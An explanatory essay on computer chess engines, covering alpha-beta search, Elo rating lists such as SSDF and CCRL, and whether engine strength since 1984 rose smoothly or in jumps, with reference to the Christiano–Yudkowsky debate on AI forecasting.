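# Progress in computer chess since Deep Blue: sudden jumps or steady gains?

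## How chess programs work and how their strength is measured

A chess engine is a program that plays chess. Engines rose from the level of a club player in the early 1980s to far above the human world champion, and volunteers measured their strength for most of that period. AI forecasters care whether the gains were steady or came in a few large jumps, because few other tasks have such a long record of measured performance. If the record is smooth, extending past trends is a reasonable way to guess when AI will reach a given level at another task, but if progress came in jumps, trends give little warning. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, treats engine ratings as one case in a wider search for sudden jumps in technology, and adds that some people long took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence.

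### Searching a tree of moves

According to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, an engine has three main parts: one represents the board and generates legal moves, one scores positions, and one searches. The scoring part, called the evaluation function, assigns a number to a position without looking ahead. A traditional evaluation function adds up the values of the pieces in hundredths of a pawn (300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, about 500 for a rook, 850 to 1,000 for a queen), then adjusts the total for factors such as pawn structure, mobility and king safety. This score is crude. If White has just won a knight, the count favours White even when Black can take White's queen on the next move.

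The search makes up for this. The engine generates every legal move, every reply to each move, every answer to each reply, and so on to some depth. One move by one side is a ply, and each position the engine examines is a node. The engine applies its evaluation function to the positions at the bottom of the tree, then carries the scores back up by a method called minimax. It keeps the highest score where it is to move and the lowest where the opponent is to move, because it assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the engine.

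The size of the tree makes it hard to search. A typical position offers 30 to 40 legal moves. With 35 moves at every turn, each extra ply multiplies the work by 35, so a search of two plies ends in 1,225 positions, four plies in about 1.5 million and six plies in about 1.8 billion.

Alpha-beta pruning removes most of that work without changing the answer. Suppose the engine can choose between three moves and the opponent has three replies to each. The scores, in pawns from the engine's side, are these:

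| Move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value after the opponent's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

A full search scores all nine positions and picks C. An engine with alpha-beta pruning scores the three replies to A and finds that A is worth 3. It then scores the first reply to B, gets 2, and skips the other two, because the opponent can hold B to 2 or less whatever they score. The first reply to C scores 6, which is higher than 3, so the engine has to score the other two as well. It scores seven positions instead of nine and still picks C.

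The order in which the engine examines moves matters a good deal. Had it started with C, worth 4, it could have dropped both A and B after a single reply each, examining five replies in total. On a real chess tree, the work in the best case grows by a factor of about 6 per ply (the square root of 35) instead of 35. A six-ply search then examines 85,749 end positions instead of 1.8 billion, and the same computer can search about twice as deep.

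Engines therefore put a lot of effort into ordering moves well. They search to one ply, then two, then three, and use the results of each search to sort the moves for the next. They store the positions they have scored in a large table, so they don't have to search a position again when a different order of moves leads to it. They also follow captures and checks past the nominal depth until the position is quiet, which addresses the problem of the lost queen described above.

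Later engines cut the search further, at the risk of missing something. Regan credits two such techniques with much of the gain from software. With late move reductions, the engine searches only the first few moves in its sorted list to full depth and searches the rest less deeply. With null-move pruning, the engine lets one side skip a turn, and if that side still stands well enough, it abandons the line without searching it fully. A reduced search may overlook a forced mate until the nominal depth is well beyond the length of the mate, but reductions alone can bring the growth of the search per ply below a factor of 2.

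How much deeper a faster computer can search depends on the program, which affects any attempt to divide the credit between chips and programmers. Doubling a computer's speed adds about 0.4 of a ply when each ply takes six times as much computation as the last, and a whole ply when each takes twice as much. However, a ply of a pruned search is worth less than a ply of a full search.

### What a difference in Elo means

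Testers express an engine's strength as an Elo rating, on the scale that the World Chess Federation has used for human players since 1971. The difference between two ratings predicts the share of the points that each side will score, where a win counts one point and a draw half a point. If *d* is the stronger player's lead in rating points, that player's expected share is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

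For a lead of 200 points the exponent is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or 0.76.

| Rating lead | 10^(−d/400) | Expected share | Expected result of 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.750 | 0.571 | 57–43 |
| 100 | 0.562 | 0.640 | 64–36 |
| 200 | 0.316 | 0.760 | 76–24 |
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.909 | 91–9 |

The formula uses only the differences between players' ratings. Adding 500 points to every player in a pool would leave every prediction unchanged, so a rating such as 3500 is meaningful only within its own pool. The formula also does not distinguish between different ways of reaching the same score. A score of 76% over 100 games can mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. On the human scale, players loosely call anyone rated above 2200 a master, a grandmaster needs 2500, and Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014.

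Testers use the formula in reverse to calculate the rating difference from an observed score. A result of 28–12 over forty games is a 70% score, which corresponds to a lead of 147 points. In the mid-1990s, SSDF, the Swedish Chess Computer Association, warned its readers that two equally strong machines could produce exactly that score. This would be rare (about two and a half standard deviations from an even score, even if no game ended in a draw), but the possibility explains why the lists rest on so many games.

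### How the rating lists are made

SSDF began its list in 1984. Its members ran the tests at home on their own computers, at the pace of serious human tournaments, with two hours for the first forty moves. A match between two PC programs required two PCs because each engine could keep calculating during its opponent's turn, which chess programmers call pondering. The normal match was twenty games. SSDF tried to give each engine a variety of opponents, including old ones, because a developer might have tuned the program's opening book (its stored table of opening moves) against current rivals but probably not against older machines. It regarded matches between engines more than 400 points apart as meaningless. By the end of 1994, 132 testers had played over 40,000 games. The last list, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023), is based on 164,540 games by 440 computers, where "computer"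 means an engine on a particular machine.

Two other volunteer groups, CCRL (Computer Chess Rating Lists) and CEGT (Chess Engines Grand Tournament), started in 2005, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. CCRL roughly compensates for differences in hardware by adjusting the time limit. The standard for its main list is forty moves in fifteen minutes on an Intel i7-4770K processor. Testers with other computers run a benchmark and adjust the time limit to match. Under earlier rules, which allowed forty minutes on an older AMD chip, a computer that took 55 seconds to complete a 48-second benchmark got 46 minutes. CCRL also turns pondering off and replaces the engines' own opening books with general-purpose books of at most twelve moves a side. An engine that can use several processors keeps that advantage, and CCRL lists the number of processors beside its name.

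CEGT keeps separate lists for different speeds of play, some with pondering on. Its list for games at 40 moves in 20 minutes passed two million games in August 2025 (Schüle, 2025, *CEGT*), twelve times as many as SSDF collected in forty years, though CEGT's games were played much faster.

All three groups publish error bars. In an SSDF example, the engine Genius 3.0 on a 90 MHz Pentium is rated 2440, +54/−49, which means a 95% chance that its true rating lies between 2391 and 2494. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many games. On the December 2023 list, Stockfish 16 had a margin of about 49 points after 200 games, while Stockfish 10 had a margin of 24 after 920. Margins on CEGT's big list are commonly between 13 and 17 points.

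Tying the numbers to human ratings is harder. SSDF entered computers in serious tournaments, played several hundred games against people and used the results to set the level of its list on the Swedish scale, which it estimated was about 150 points below the American one. It then had to lower that level repeatedly. Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF* lists six reductions between 1985 and 1989 that total about 180 points, and another of 100 points in 2000, because the top engines were rated too high relative to humans. These reductions don't change the gaps between programs within a list, but they create false dips in any series that combines the ratings as SSDF originally printed them.

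CCRL's conditions provide only for games between engines, so they don't tie its ratings to human play. An engine's rating can also differ by hundreds of points between CCRL lists. RamaChess (2026), an archive of engine games, put Stockfish 18 at about 3653 on CCRL's main list in April 2026. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) put the same engine at 4093 and 3829 on two other CCRL lists, for games that start from shuffled positions.

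The size of a rating point may differ too. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that games between engines stretch the scale, because engines share the same main strengths and a small edge in them repeatedly decides games. Against humans, the top engines would perform below their ratings and the bottom ones above. An unfinished analysis in ChessBase's *Computers vs computers and humans* partly supports this. The strongest computers scored below expectation against humans rated more than 100 points beneath them, but above expectation against players rated over 2600. Neither source establishes how large the effect is. Kaufman (2023), a grandmaster and co-author of the engine Komodo, thought that the calculation method also affected the scale. In *CCRL question re bayeselo*, he attributed the narrower spread of CCRL's ratings, compared with CEGT's, to an outdated assumption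 about draws. An even stretch or squeeze would have little effect on a comparison of steady gains and jumps within one list, since it would change both in the same proportion. Comparing the yearly gain on one list with the size of a jump on another would be unreliable.

### What a rating list can hide

Hardware is the biggest problem for a long series. SSDF moved to faster computers every few years, so increases in its leading engine's rating reflect both better programs and faster hardware. In 1995, SSDF's rule of thumb was about 70 points for each doubling of processor speed. It also ran some engines on two machines, which gives a direct measure of the hardware's effect. The first pair below appeared in ChessBase's *Fritz tops the computer lists* (2002), the next two in Sandin and Haworth's *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2018-10* (2019), and the last in the final SSDF list.

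| Engine | Slower machine | Faster machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiarcs 8.0 | K6-2 450 MHz: 2591 | Athlon 1200 MHz: 2671 | 80 |
| Naum 4 | Athlon 1.2 GHz: 2996 | Q6600 2.4 GHz: 3120 | 124 |
| Stockfish 8 | Q6600 2.4 GHz: 3416 | Ryzen 1800X 3.6 GHz: 3430 | 14 |
| Arasan 23.4 | Q6600 2.4 GHz: 3444 | Ryzen 1800X 3.6 GHz: 3523 | 79 |

The spread is wide, but some of it is noise, because Stockfish 8 had played only 280 games on the slower machine and its rating there had a margin of error of about 45 points. Still, a change of computer can add as much to a rating as a good new version of an engine. In 2008 SSDF introduced a new processor and a new leading engine at the same time, so that year is the hardest in the series to interpret.

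Yearly ratings can also hide whether engines improved suddenly or gradually. AI Impacts used one figure per year, the rating of the best engine at the end of December. A single 100-point gain in January therefore looks the same in its data as a dozen small updates that add up to 100 points by Christmas. Testing delays make the timing of gains even less certain. SSDF required at least 100 games before it listed a machine, and one autumn in the 1990s it started testing the engine Fritz 3.0 late because the publisher had not sent the diskettes.

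SSDF could test only machines that its members owned or could borrow, so some reached its list late or never. In the mid-1990s the list lacked the TASC R30, a strong and expensive chess computer, because no retailer would lend one, though it does appear on later lists. More seriously, the lists never included Deep Blue, which IBM built to beat the world champion, as it did in 1997, and never sold. The lists therefore show the best engines that enthusiasts could get, and would miss a jump made inside a company's laboratory. Regan points out that special machines of this kind left at most a dozen or so games per version under tournament conditions, too few to fix a rating. The gap also matters for popular charts that draw on the lists, such as Our World in Data's *Chess ability of the best computers* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023), which uses data from SSDF and Chess.com.

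Picking out the leader also introduces a bias, because the engine at the top of a list is likely to have had some luck. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) reported that Lc0 0.29.0, an engine built around a neural network, had entered at 3610 after 297 games. By the end of that year, after 600 games, its rating had dropped to 3586. SSDF denied that new engines tend to start too high, since it had followed 28 of them and found that half rose and half fell. But it conceded that most of those that fell had been highly rated, which it attributed to pure chance. Noisy ratings should produce this pattern, and a chart that shows only the leaders picks out exactly these engines. The error is tens of points, so it can create or hide a small jump but not a large one.

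A developer who tests a new version against the old one will usually overstate the gain. The two share an evaluation function and most of its blind spots, so whatever the new version does better decides the games. Against an unrelated opponent, their shared faults lose points again. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson had his machine Belle play itself at different depths and found a gain of about 200 Elo points per extra ply, though a follow-up found smaller gains past depth seven. Hans Berliner, who ran similar experiments, warned in 1990 that such projections had repeatedly come out too high. The rival team behind Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, was projecting a rating of 3400 for a search of 14 or 15 plies. When Regan wrote in 2017, the leading engine competition listed no engine above 3230. A rating list reduces the problem by mixing opponents, so its figures are more reliable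 than the gains developers announce with a release.

### Names and dates, 1997 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beats the world champion, Garry Kasparov |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz draws a match with Vladimir Kramnik |
| 2003 | Deep Junior draws a match with Kasparov |
| 2005 | Fruit 2.1 appears with public source code; Hydra beats Michael Adams; CCRL and CEGT start; first release of Rybka (December) |
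| 2006 | Deep Fritz beats Kramnik |
| 2008 | Rybka 3; first release of Stockfish |
| 2011 | The International Computer Games Association strips Rybka of its world titles |
| 2017 | DeepMind presents AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself |
| 2018 | Lc0, an open-source engine on the same lines |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12, with a small neural network (NNUE) as its evaluation function |
| December 2023 | Last SSDF list |
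| January 2026 | Stockfish 18 |
| September 2026 | CCRL begins testing Stockfish 19 |

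## The case that progress was smooth

Between the end of 1984 and the end of 2023, the top rating on SSDF's list rose from 1631 to 3586, an average of about 50 points a year. The table shows the strongest engine's rating at each date and the change since the previous entry. The series has no figure for 1994, so the change listed for 1995 covers two years.

| Year | Leader | Rating | Change | Year | Leader | Rating | Change |
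|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | | 2005 | Shredder 9.0 | 2808 | +8 |
| 1985 | Mephisto Amsterdam | 1827 | +196 | 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | +94 |
| 1986 | Mephisto Amsterdam | 1827 | 0 | 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 2935 | +33 |
| 1987 | Mephisto Dallas | 1923 | +96 | 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3238 | +303 |
| 1988 | Mephisto MM 4 | 1993 | +70 | 2009 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3232 | −6 |
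| 1989 | Mephisto Portorose | 2027 | +34 | 2010 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3227 | −5 |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 2138 | +111 | 2011 | Deep Rybka 4 | 3216 | −11 |
| 1991 | Mephisto Vancouver | 2127 | −11 | 2012 | Deep Rybka 4 | 3221 | +5 |
| 1992 | ChessMachine Schröder 3.0 | 2174 | +47 | 2013 | Komodo 5.1 | 3241 | +20 |
| 1993 | Mephisto Genius 2.0 | 2235 | +61 | 2014 | Komodo 7.0 | 3295 | +54 |
| 1995 | MChess Pro 5.0 | 2306 | +71 | 2015 | Stockfish 6 | 3334 | +39 |
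| 1996 | Rebel 8.0 | 2337 | +31 | 2016 | Komodo 9.1 | 3366 | +32 |
| 1997 | Hiarcs 6.0 | 2418 | +81 | 2017 | Komodo 11.01 | 3406 | +40 |
| 1998 | Fritz 5.0 | 2460 | +42 | 2018 | Stockfish 9 | 3502 | +96 |
| 1999 | Chess Tiger 12.0 | 2594 | +134 | 2019 | Stockfish 10 | 3529 | +27 |
| 2000 | Fritz 6.0 | 2607 | +13 | 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3573 | +44 |
| 2001 | Chess Tiger 14.0 | 2709 | +102 | 2021 | Stockfish 13 | 3578 | +5 |
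| 2002 | Deep Fritz 7.0 | 2759 | +50 | 2022 | Lc0 | 3575 | −3 |
| 2003 | Shredder 7.04 | 2791 | +32 | 2023 | Lc0 0.29.0 | 3586 | +11 |
| 2004 | Shredder 8.0 | 2800 | +9 | | | | |

The figures for 2021 and 2022 are calculated from the gaps between the leader and other engines in *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022) and *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022). The 2023 figure is from the final list.

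The frontier rose at nearly the same rate for thirty years, gaining 48 points a year from 1985 to 1995, 50 from 1995 to 2005 and 53 from 2005 to 2015. It then slowed to 32 a year. (Starting in 1984 would raise the first figure to 61, because of the large gain in 1985.) Even the jump of 2008 disappears over a slightly longer period, since the frontier gained 306 points from 2007 to 2013, or 51 a year.

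Yearly gains were much less regular. The median one-year change was 34 points, and the standard deviation was 62, more than the average gain. In ten of the 37 years the frontier gained fewer than 10 points or fell, and in five it gained more than 100. Some of this variation is measurement error. Leaving out 2008 reduces the standard deviation to 46.

A straight line fitted to the whole series accounts for 98% of the variation in the ratings, but this isn't strong evidence of smoothness. Eight level five-year stretches, separated by sudden jumps of about 280 points, would fit a straight line just as well. Almost any series that rises this far for this long will fit one closely, so testing for smoothness requires examining the individual steps.

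### How AI Impacts measured the jumps

AI Impacts published such a test in February 2020. It measures each step in years of earlier progress, and calls a step a discontinuity if it put progress far ahead of its expected date. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure, which for chess works as follows:

1. Take the rating of the best engine at the end of each year.
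2. Assume that the ratings follow a straight line. (Whether a straight line in Elo amounts to exponential progress is a separate question.)
3. For each year, calculate the past rate as the average yearly gain between the first rating in the trend and the last one before that year.
4. Divide the new gain by the past rate, which converts it into years.
5. Subtract the number of years that actually passed.

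Computer chess ratings rose from 1631 in 1984 to 2935 in 2007, a gain of 1,304 points in 23 years, or 56.7 a year. In 2008, Deep Rybka 3 added 303 points. At the past rate, that gain would have taken 303/56.7 = 5.3 years. It took one, so the discontinuity is 4.3 years. The same calculation gives much smaller discontinuities for other years with large gains and for the year of Deep Blue's victory.

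| Year | Past rate (points a year) | Gain | Years of progress | Discontinuity in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 58.8 | 81 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 1999 | 59.2 | 134 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 2001 | 61.0 | 102 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 2006 | 56.0 | 94 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 2008 | 56.7 | 303 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 2018 | 53.8 | 96 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The gain of 196 points in 1985 doesn't count, because the method requires at least two earlier points to establish a trend.

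AI Impacts found no substantial discontinuity in computer chess between 1984 and 2018, meaning no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. It put the 2008 jump at four years, called it notable against otherwise very regular progress, and attributed it partly to new hardware and partly to better software. Extending the calculation to 2023 adds no further jumps, since the gain in every year after 2018 was below average.

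This test could have detected a jump in chess. For a ten-year discontinuity in 2008, an engine would have needed to make eleven years of progress in one year, a gain of 624 points. That would have put it at 3559, a level the frontier did not reach until 2020. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found at least one discontinuity of ten years or more in 20 of the 38 technological trends it studied. That share is weak evidence about technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that people suspected of having jumps. But it does show that the method can find jumps, and that progress in chess was smoother than in many of the trends studied.

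### Why competition might keep progress gradual

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used the chess record in a 2021 written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to become powerful abruptly. Christiano asked him what a graph of chess engine quality over time would look like. Yudkowsky guessed that the slope rose a bit for Deep Blue, levelled off, and jumped again with DeepMind's Alpha programs, though he said he had no strong opinion. Christiano then posted the SSDF series, whose one large jump came in 2008, well after Deep Blue and before the Alpha programs. However, SSDF tested neither Deep Blue nor AlphaZero, so its list was a poor test of Yudkowsky's guess.

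Christiano's explanation for the smoothness is more useful for forecasting than the graph, because it implies where else to expect smooth progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises it. If people can build something useful today, they could probably have built a slightly worse but still worthwhile version a little earlier. When many people compete on the same measure, they constantly look for such improvements and use each one as soon as it works, so a simple change that brought an enormous gain would not stay undiscovered for long. By the time anyone reaches a high level, others are already close to it, so large gaps don't open easily or last.

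The argument depends on people trying to improve the measure in question. Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution, in which a fairly small change from chimpanzee-like ancestors led to science and technology. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for those abilities, so large gains were still available. He expects AI development to be different because developers optimise directly for usefulness.

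Computer chess fits the condition about as well as any field could. Anyone could measure an engine by playing games against it, and a good result helped to sell it. ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists* printed SSDF's standings above an offer of Deep Rybka 3 for 99.90 euros. The competition was also close. At every year-end from 1996 to 2003, the leading engine came from a different family than the year before. *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) puts Rebel 8, Hiarcs 6 and Genius 5 within seven points of one another on the same 90 MHz Pentium. During those years the frontier never gained more than 134 points in a year. The 303-point jump, by contrast, came from Rybka, which had already led for two years.

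This pattern is what we would expect if Christiano's argument is right, but it is based on very few cases, and faster computers also contributed to the gains of the 1990s. Competition may make large gaps rare and short-lived, but it did not prevent the jump, which happened in a field full of experienced competitors. In the ChessBase table, Deep Rybka 3 was 142 points above the second-placed Deep Fritz 11 on the same type of computer.

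Christiano argued that fast progress was possible in the board game Go because so few people had been working on it. He estimated that Go programs had been improving by about 200 Elo points a year and that, by DeepMind's figures, AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took about five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of schedule. He allowed at least two years for more computing power during play, and something for self-play exaggerating differences, but his best guess was still about ten years. By his estimate, the jump in Go was more than twice as large as the biggest on SSDF's chess list. This supports his account of when jumps happen, though two games are a small sample and his Go figures were rough.

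Yudkowsky objected less to the chess data than to how such records were used. He argued that progress can look gradual once somebody has found the right quantity to plot, and still be abrupt in the ways that matter to people. He also thought that anyone who likes smooth graphs can find some industry that has one. He and Christiano agreed that part of their disagreement was whether advanced AI will resemble an industry, with many firms making steady improvements, or an innovation, like the first aeroplane. Christiano answered that innovations usually start out too weak to matter much, and have become industries by the time they do matter. The chess series begins in 1984, when several companies already sold chess computers, so it covers only the industrial phase and can't settle this question.

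### Testing the result

AI Impacts took its ratings from Wikipedia and says it did not verify them. SSDF's later lists allow a check, because they rate old and new engines on a single scale. The 2020 list from Sandin and Haworth includes the leaders from 1990 to 2019, and its ratings up to 2006 are within seven points of those AI Impacts used. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-02* (Sandin and Haworth, 2019) gives the 1989 leader 2031, against AI Impacts' 2027. After 2006 the differences are larger, and the largest is for Deep Rybka 3, whose rating had dropped from 3238 to 3194 as it played more games. With the 2020 ratings, the 2008 jump shrinks from 303 points to 271, and the discontinuity from 4.3 years to 3.8.

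The comparison also shows that the series' ratings for the 1990s match SSDF's later scale, so the 100-point reduction of 2000 creates no false dip. SSDF rated Genius 3.0 on a 90 MHz Pentium at 2440 in the mid-1990s, but the same combination is rated 2313 on the 2020 list. Even if the first rating in the series, the Novag's 1631, were wrong by 100 points in either direction, the 2008 discontinuity would still be between 4.0 and 4.8 years.

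Other charts add less support than they seem to, because AI Impacts, Our World in Data and Christiano all looked at the same SSDF series. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) took its ratings for 1985 to 2019 from a Chess.com video that had used SSDF's data, and took its later ratings directly from SSDF.

Deep Blue is the most serious omission. To count as a ten-year discontinuity in 1997, it would have needed a rating of about 2984 on SSDF's scale, which is 647 points above the 1996 leader and a level that engines on the list did not reach until 2008. It would have needed only about 2650 to replace 2008 as the largest jump in the record. Including Deep Blue could therefore change which jump was the largest, but the finding that there was no ten-year jump would hold even if Deep Blue was well ahead of its time.

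Using one rating per year can make a small jump look gradual, but a jump equal to ten years of progress would still be visible, because it would add about 600 points to that year's total. If the whole gain of 2008 came in one day, the discontinuity was 5.3 years of progress instead of 4.3.

The choice of baseline matters more. AI Impacts lets researchers judge where a trend begins, and its four-year figure matches a trend that begins in 1984. But progress was slower just before the jump, with the frontier gaining only 35 points a year from 2002 to 2007. Measured against that rate, the 2008 discontinuity was 7.6 years, which is much closer to ten but still below it.

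The ten-year threshold is arbitrary. AI Impacts chose it to pick out dramatic events across many technologies, and a smaller jump can be a big change for the people involved. A lead of 303 points would hardly have looked like steady progress to a rival publisher, or to a forecaster asked about the next two years. By the Elo formula, it means scoring 85% against the previous leader. In SSDF's tests, Deep Rybka 3 similarly took 86% of the points against opponents with an average rating of 2924.

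Finally, the method detects only sudden gains. It doesn't flag 2008 to 2012, when the frontier fell by 17 points, or 2020 to 2023, when it rose by only 13. Predictions based on the trend would have been wrong in both periods.

### How well the trend predicted ratings

A more direct test is to work out what a forecaster would have predicted if, every five years, they had extended the current rating five years ahead at the average rate since 1984.

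| Forecast made at the end of | Forecast for | Predicted rating | Actual rating | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1993 | 2446 | 2235 | −211 |
| 1993 | 1998 | 2571 | 2460 | −111 |
| 1998 | 2003 | 2756 | 2791 | +35 |
| 2003 | 2008 | 3096 | 3238 | +142 |
| 2008 | 2013 | 3573 | 3241 | −332 |
| 2013 | 2018 | 3519 | 3502 | −17 |
| 2018 | 2023 | 3777 | 3586 | −191 |

The forecasts were off by an average of 148 points, or about three years of progress. That is accurate enough to be useful for predicting when engines will reach a given level, unless the prediction has to be right to within a year. Surprisingly, the engines fell short of the forecast in five of the seven cases, and the only large error in the other direction came from the jump of 2008.

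The case for smooth progress therefore holds in a limited form. Among the engines that SSDF tested, no single year brought more than about five years' worth of progress at the long-run rate, and five-year forecasts made by extending the trend were reasonable. The worst of them projected the usual rate of gain from the engines' level at the end of 2008, just after the jump.

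## The case that progress came in steps

The forecast made at the end of 2008 failed because the frontier then barely moved for five years. The view that chess engines improved in steps starts from periods like this. On this view, the average gain of 50 points a year is correct, but it doesn't show how the gains arrived and would not have helped anyone predict the next one.

### Steps and plateaus in the ratings

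From 2002 onwards, SSDF's series looks very uneven if the dividing lines fall where the pace changed.

| Period | Gain in points | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2005 | 49 | 16 |
| 2005–2008 | 430 | 143 |
| 2008–2013 | 3 | 1 |
| 2013–2018 | 261 | 52 |
| 2018–2023 | 84 | 17 |

Eight of these 21 years accounted for 84% of the gain, and the other thirteen averaged about 10 points each. The engine Rybka led the list during most of the first fast stretch, and Komodo and Stockfish led during the second. Recent trends predicted later gains very poorly. Extending the pace of 2002–2005 would have predicted a gain of 49 points over the next three years, but the frontier gained 430. Extending the pace of 2005–2008 would have predicted 717 points over the next five years, but the frontier gained 3.

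Gains were also concentrated in a few years over the whole record. The best five years (1985, 1990, 1999, 2001 and 2008) accounted for 43% of the rise since 1984. Random testing error would make some years look good even if engines improved at a constant rate, but it probably wouldn't produce this much concentration. If engines truly gained 50 points every year and the typical testing error was 25 points, the best five years would account for about 23% of the rise.

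However, the steps are clear only in the second half of the series, and the boundaries between them were chosen after looking at the data. Between 1985 and 2002, the frontier gained at least 97 points over every three-year span with a rating at both ends. Some of the later unevenness also arises because SSDF changes computers only occasionally, so gradual growth in processor speed appears as steps in the ratings.

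### Stacked S-curves

Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning, argued in 2021 that progress consists of "stacked sigmoids", or S-shaped curves, an argument that applies even when the overall trend is a perfectly straight line. In the comment, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, he was replying to Matthew Barnett, who had pointed out that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 roughly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank, a test of how well a model predicts text. A new method brings small gains at first, then large ones, then very few once developers have exhausted it. Progress continues only if somebody finds another method, and the earlier trend doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

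His example was Go. Before 2015 the best Go programs relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by playing out many possible continuations. Gwern said that progress with this method had stagnated, and that in 2021 programs using it alone still came nowhere near human champions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's neural-network program, can be placed on an extension of the trend line through the older programs' ratings, but that trend would have ended without the new method.

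A made-up example shows how separate inventions can produce a straight line. Suppose that each new method eventually adds 300 points, and that *t* years after its halfway point it has added

300 / (1 + e^(−t/w))

where *w* sets how slowly developers exploit it. If a new method reaches its halfway point every six years, the frontier gains 50 points a year on average. How even the gains are depends on *w*.

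| Time for a method to go from 10% to 90% of its gain | Slowest pace, points a year | Fastest pace, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 years | 3 | 150 |
| 4.4 years | 27 | 77 |
| 8.8 years | 48 | 52 |

In the last row the line is almost straight, because each method is still producing gains when the next one arrives. If no new methods followed, the frontier would still be gaining 45 points a year when the last method reached its halfway point, and a forecaster would see nothing unusual. Three years later the pace would be 24 points a year, and after six years it would be 7.

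One difficulty for this argument is that weaker methods seem to have arrived before stronger ones. If each discovery were independent of the others, a very strong method should sometimes appear before a weak one, and the best programs would jump far above the trend. Perhaps strong methods start out weak, or need computers that don't exist yet. In either case something is spacing out the gains, and a forecaster can rely on the trend for as long as that continues.

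The variation in SSDF's yearly gains gives a rough estimate of the size of each improvement. If improvements came at random and each added the same number of points at once, the variance of the yearly gain would equal the average gain multiplied by the size of one improvement. That implies improvements of about 75 points each, or about 50 if we leave out 2008. Testing error inflates this estimate, and gradual exploitation of a method shrinks it. But it suggests that a typical step in chess was worth a year or so of progress, far less than the 300 points in the made-up example. A trend that consists of many small steps would change little if any one method failed to appear.

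Computer chess ratings also kept rising through the second "AI winter", a slump in funding and enthusiasm for AI that some accounts date from 1987 to 2000. The top SSDF rating rose by an average of 53 points a year over that period.

Gwern's argument works equally well against people who predict that a trend is about to end. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) describes a Wharton team that fitted curves to a measure of AI capabilities and predicted a slowdown, just before the release of a model that didn't fit the prediction. A new method can also steepen a trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. No method steepened the trend in the chess series for long, since its pace over ten-year periods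 hardly changed before 2015.

Astral Codex Ten thought Gwern had a good point, but that it didn't refute Christiano's claim of gradual and predictable progress. That seems right about the past, but the chess record is better evidence for extending the trend a few years, when methods already in use can supply most of the gain, than for extending it for decades.

### Smooth measures and sudden abilities

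Yudkowsky tentatively guessed that the chess curve rose slightly with Deep Blue, levelled off, and then jumped with DeepMind's Alpha programs. He added that DeepMind had aimed more for generality than for strength at chess, and that he couldn't remember anyone saying chess progress had risen above its earlier trend.

The SSDF list can test only the middle part of this guess, that progress levelled off after Deep Blue. Among the engines people could buy, it did not. The best engines on the list gained 68 points a year in the five years after 1997, and 49 a year over the twenty years to 2017. Whether the frontier levelled off once Deep Blue is included depends on how strong Deep Blue was, and the last part of the guess depends on what AlphaZero added.

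His main argument, that a smooth measure can hide abrupt changes in the abilities people care about, didn't depend on a jump in the ratings. Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark when its IQ goes from 5 to 15, but the AI transforms society when its IQ goes from 66 to 200. Gwern made the same point about Penn Treebank, where a lower score is better. A model scoring 0.95 is a toy and one scoring 0.90 is largely useless, and a researcher can't tell in advance from the score that a model at 0.80 will be useful.

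Chess ratings allow an exact version of this. Suppose an engine gains 50 rating points a year while the human champion's rating stays fixed, and the two play a 100-game match with no draws.

| Years before or after the engine draws level | Engine's lead | Expected share of points | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 before | −400 | 9% | near 0% |
| 2 before | −100 | 36% | 0.2% |
| 1 before | −50 | 43% | 7% |
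| Level | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 after | +50 | 57% | 93% |
| 2 after | +100 | 64% | 99.8% |
| 8 after | +400 | 91% | near 100% |

The share of points takes sixteen years to rise from 9% to 91%, while the chance of winning the match rises from 7% to 93% in two years. Both reflect the same steady progress, so whether the change looks sudden depends on which measure people care about.

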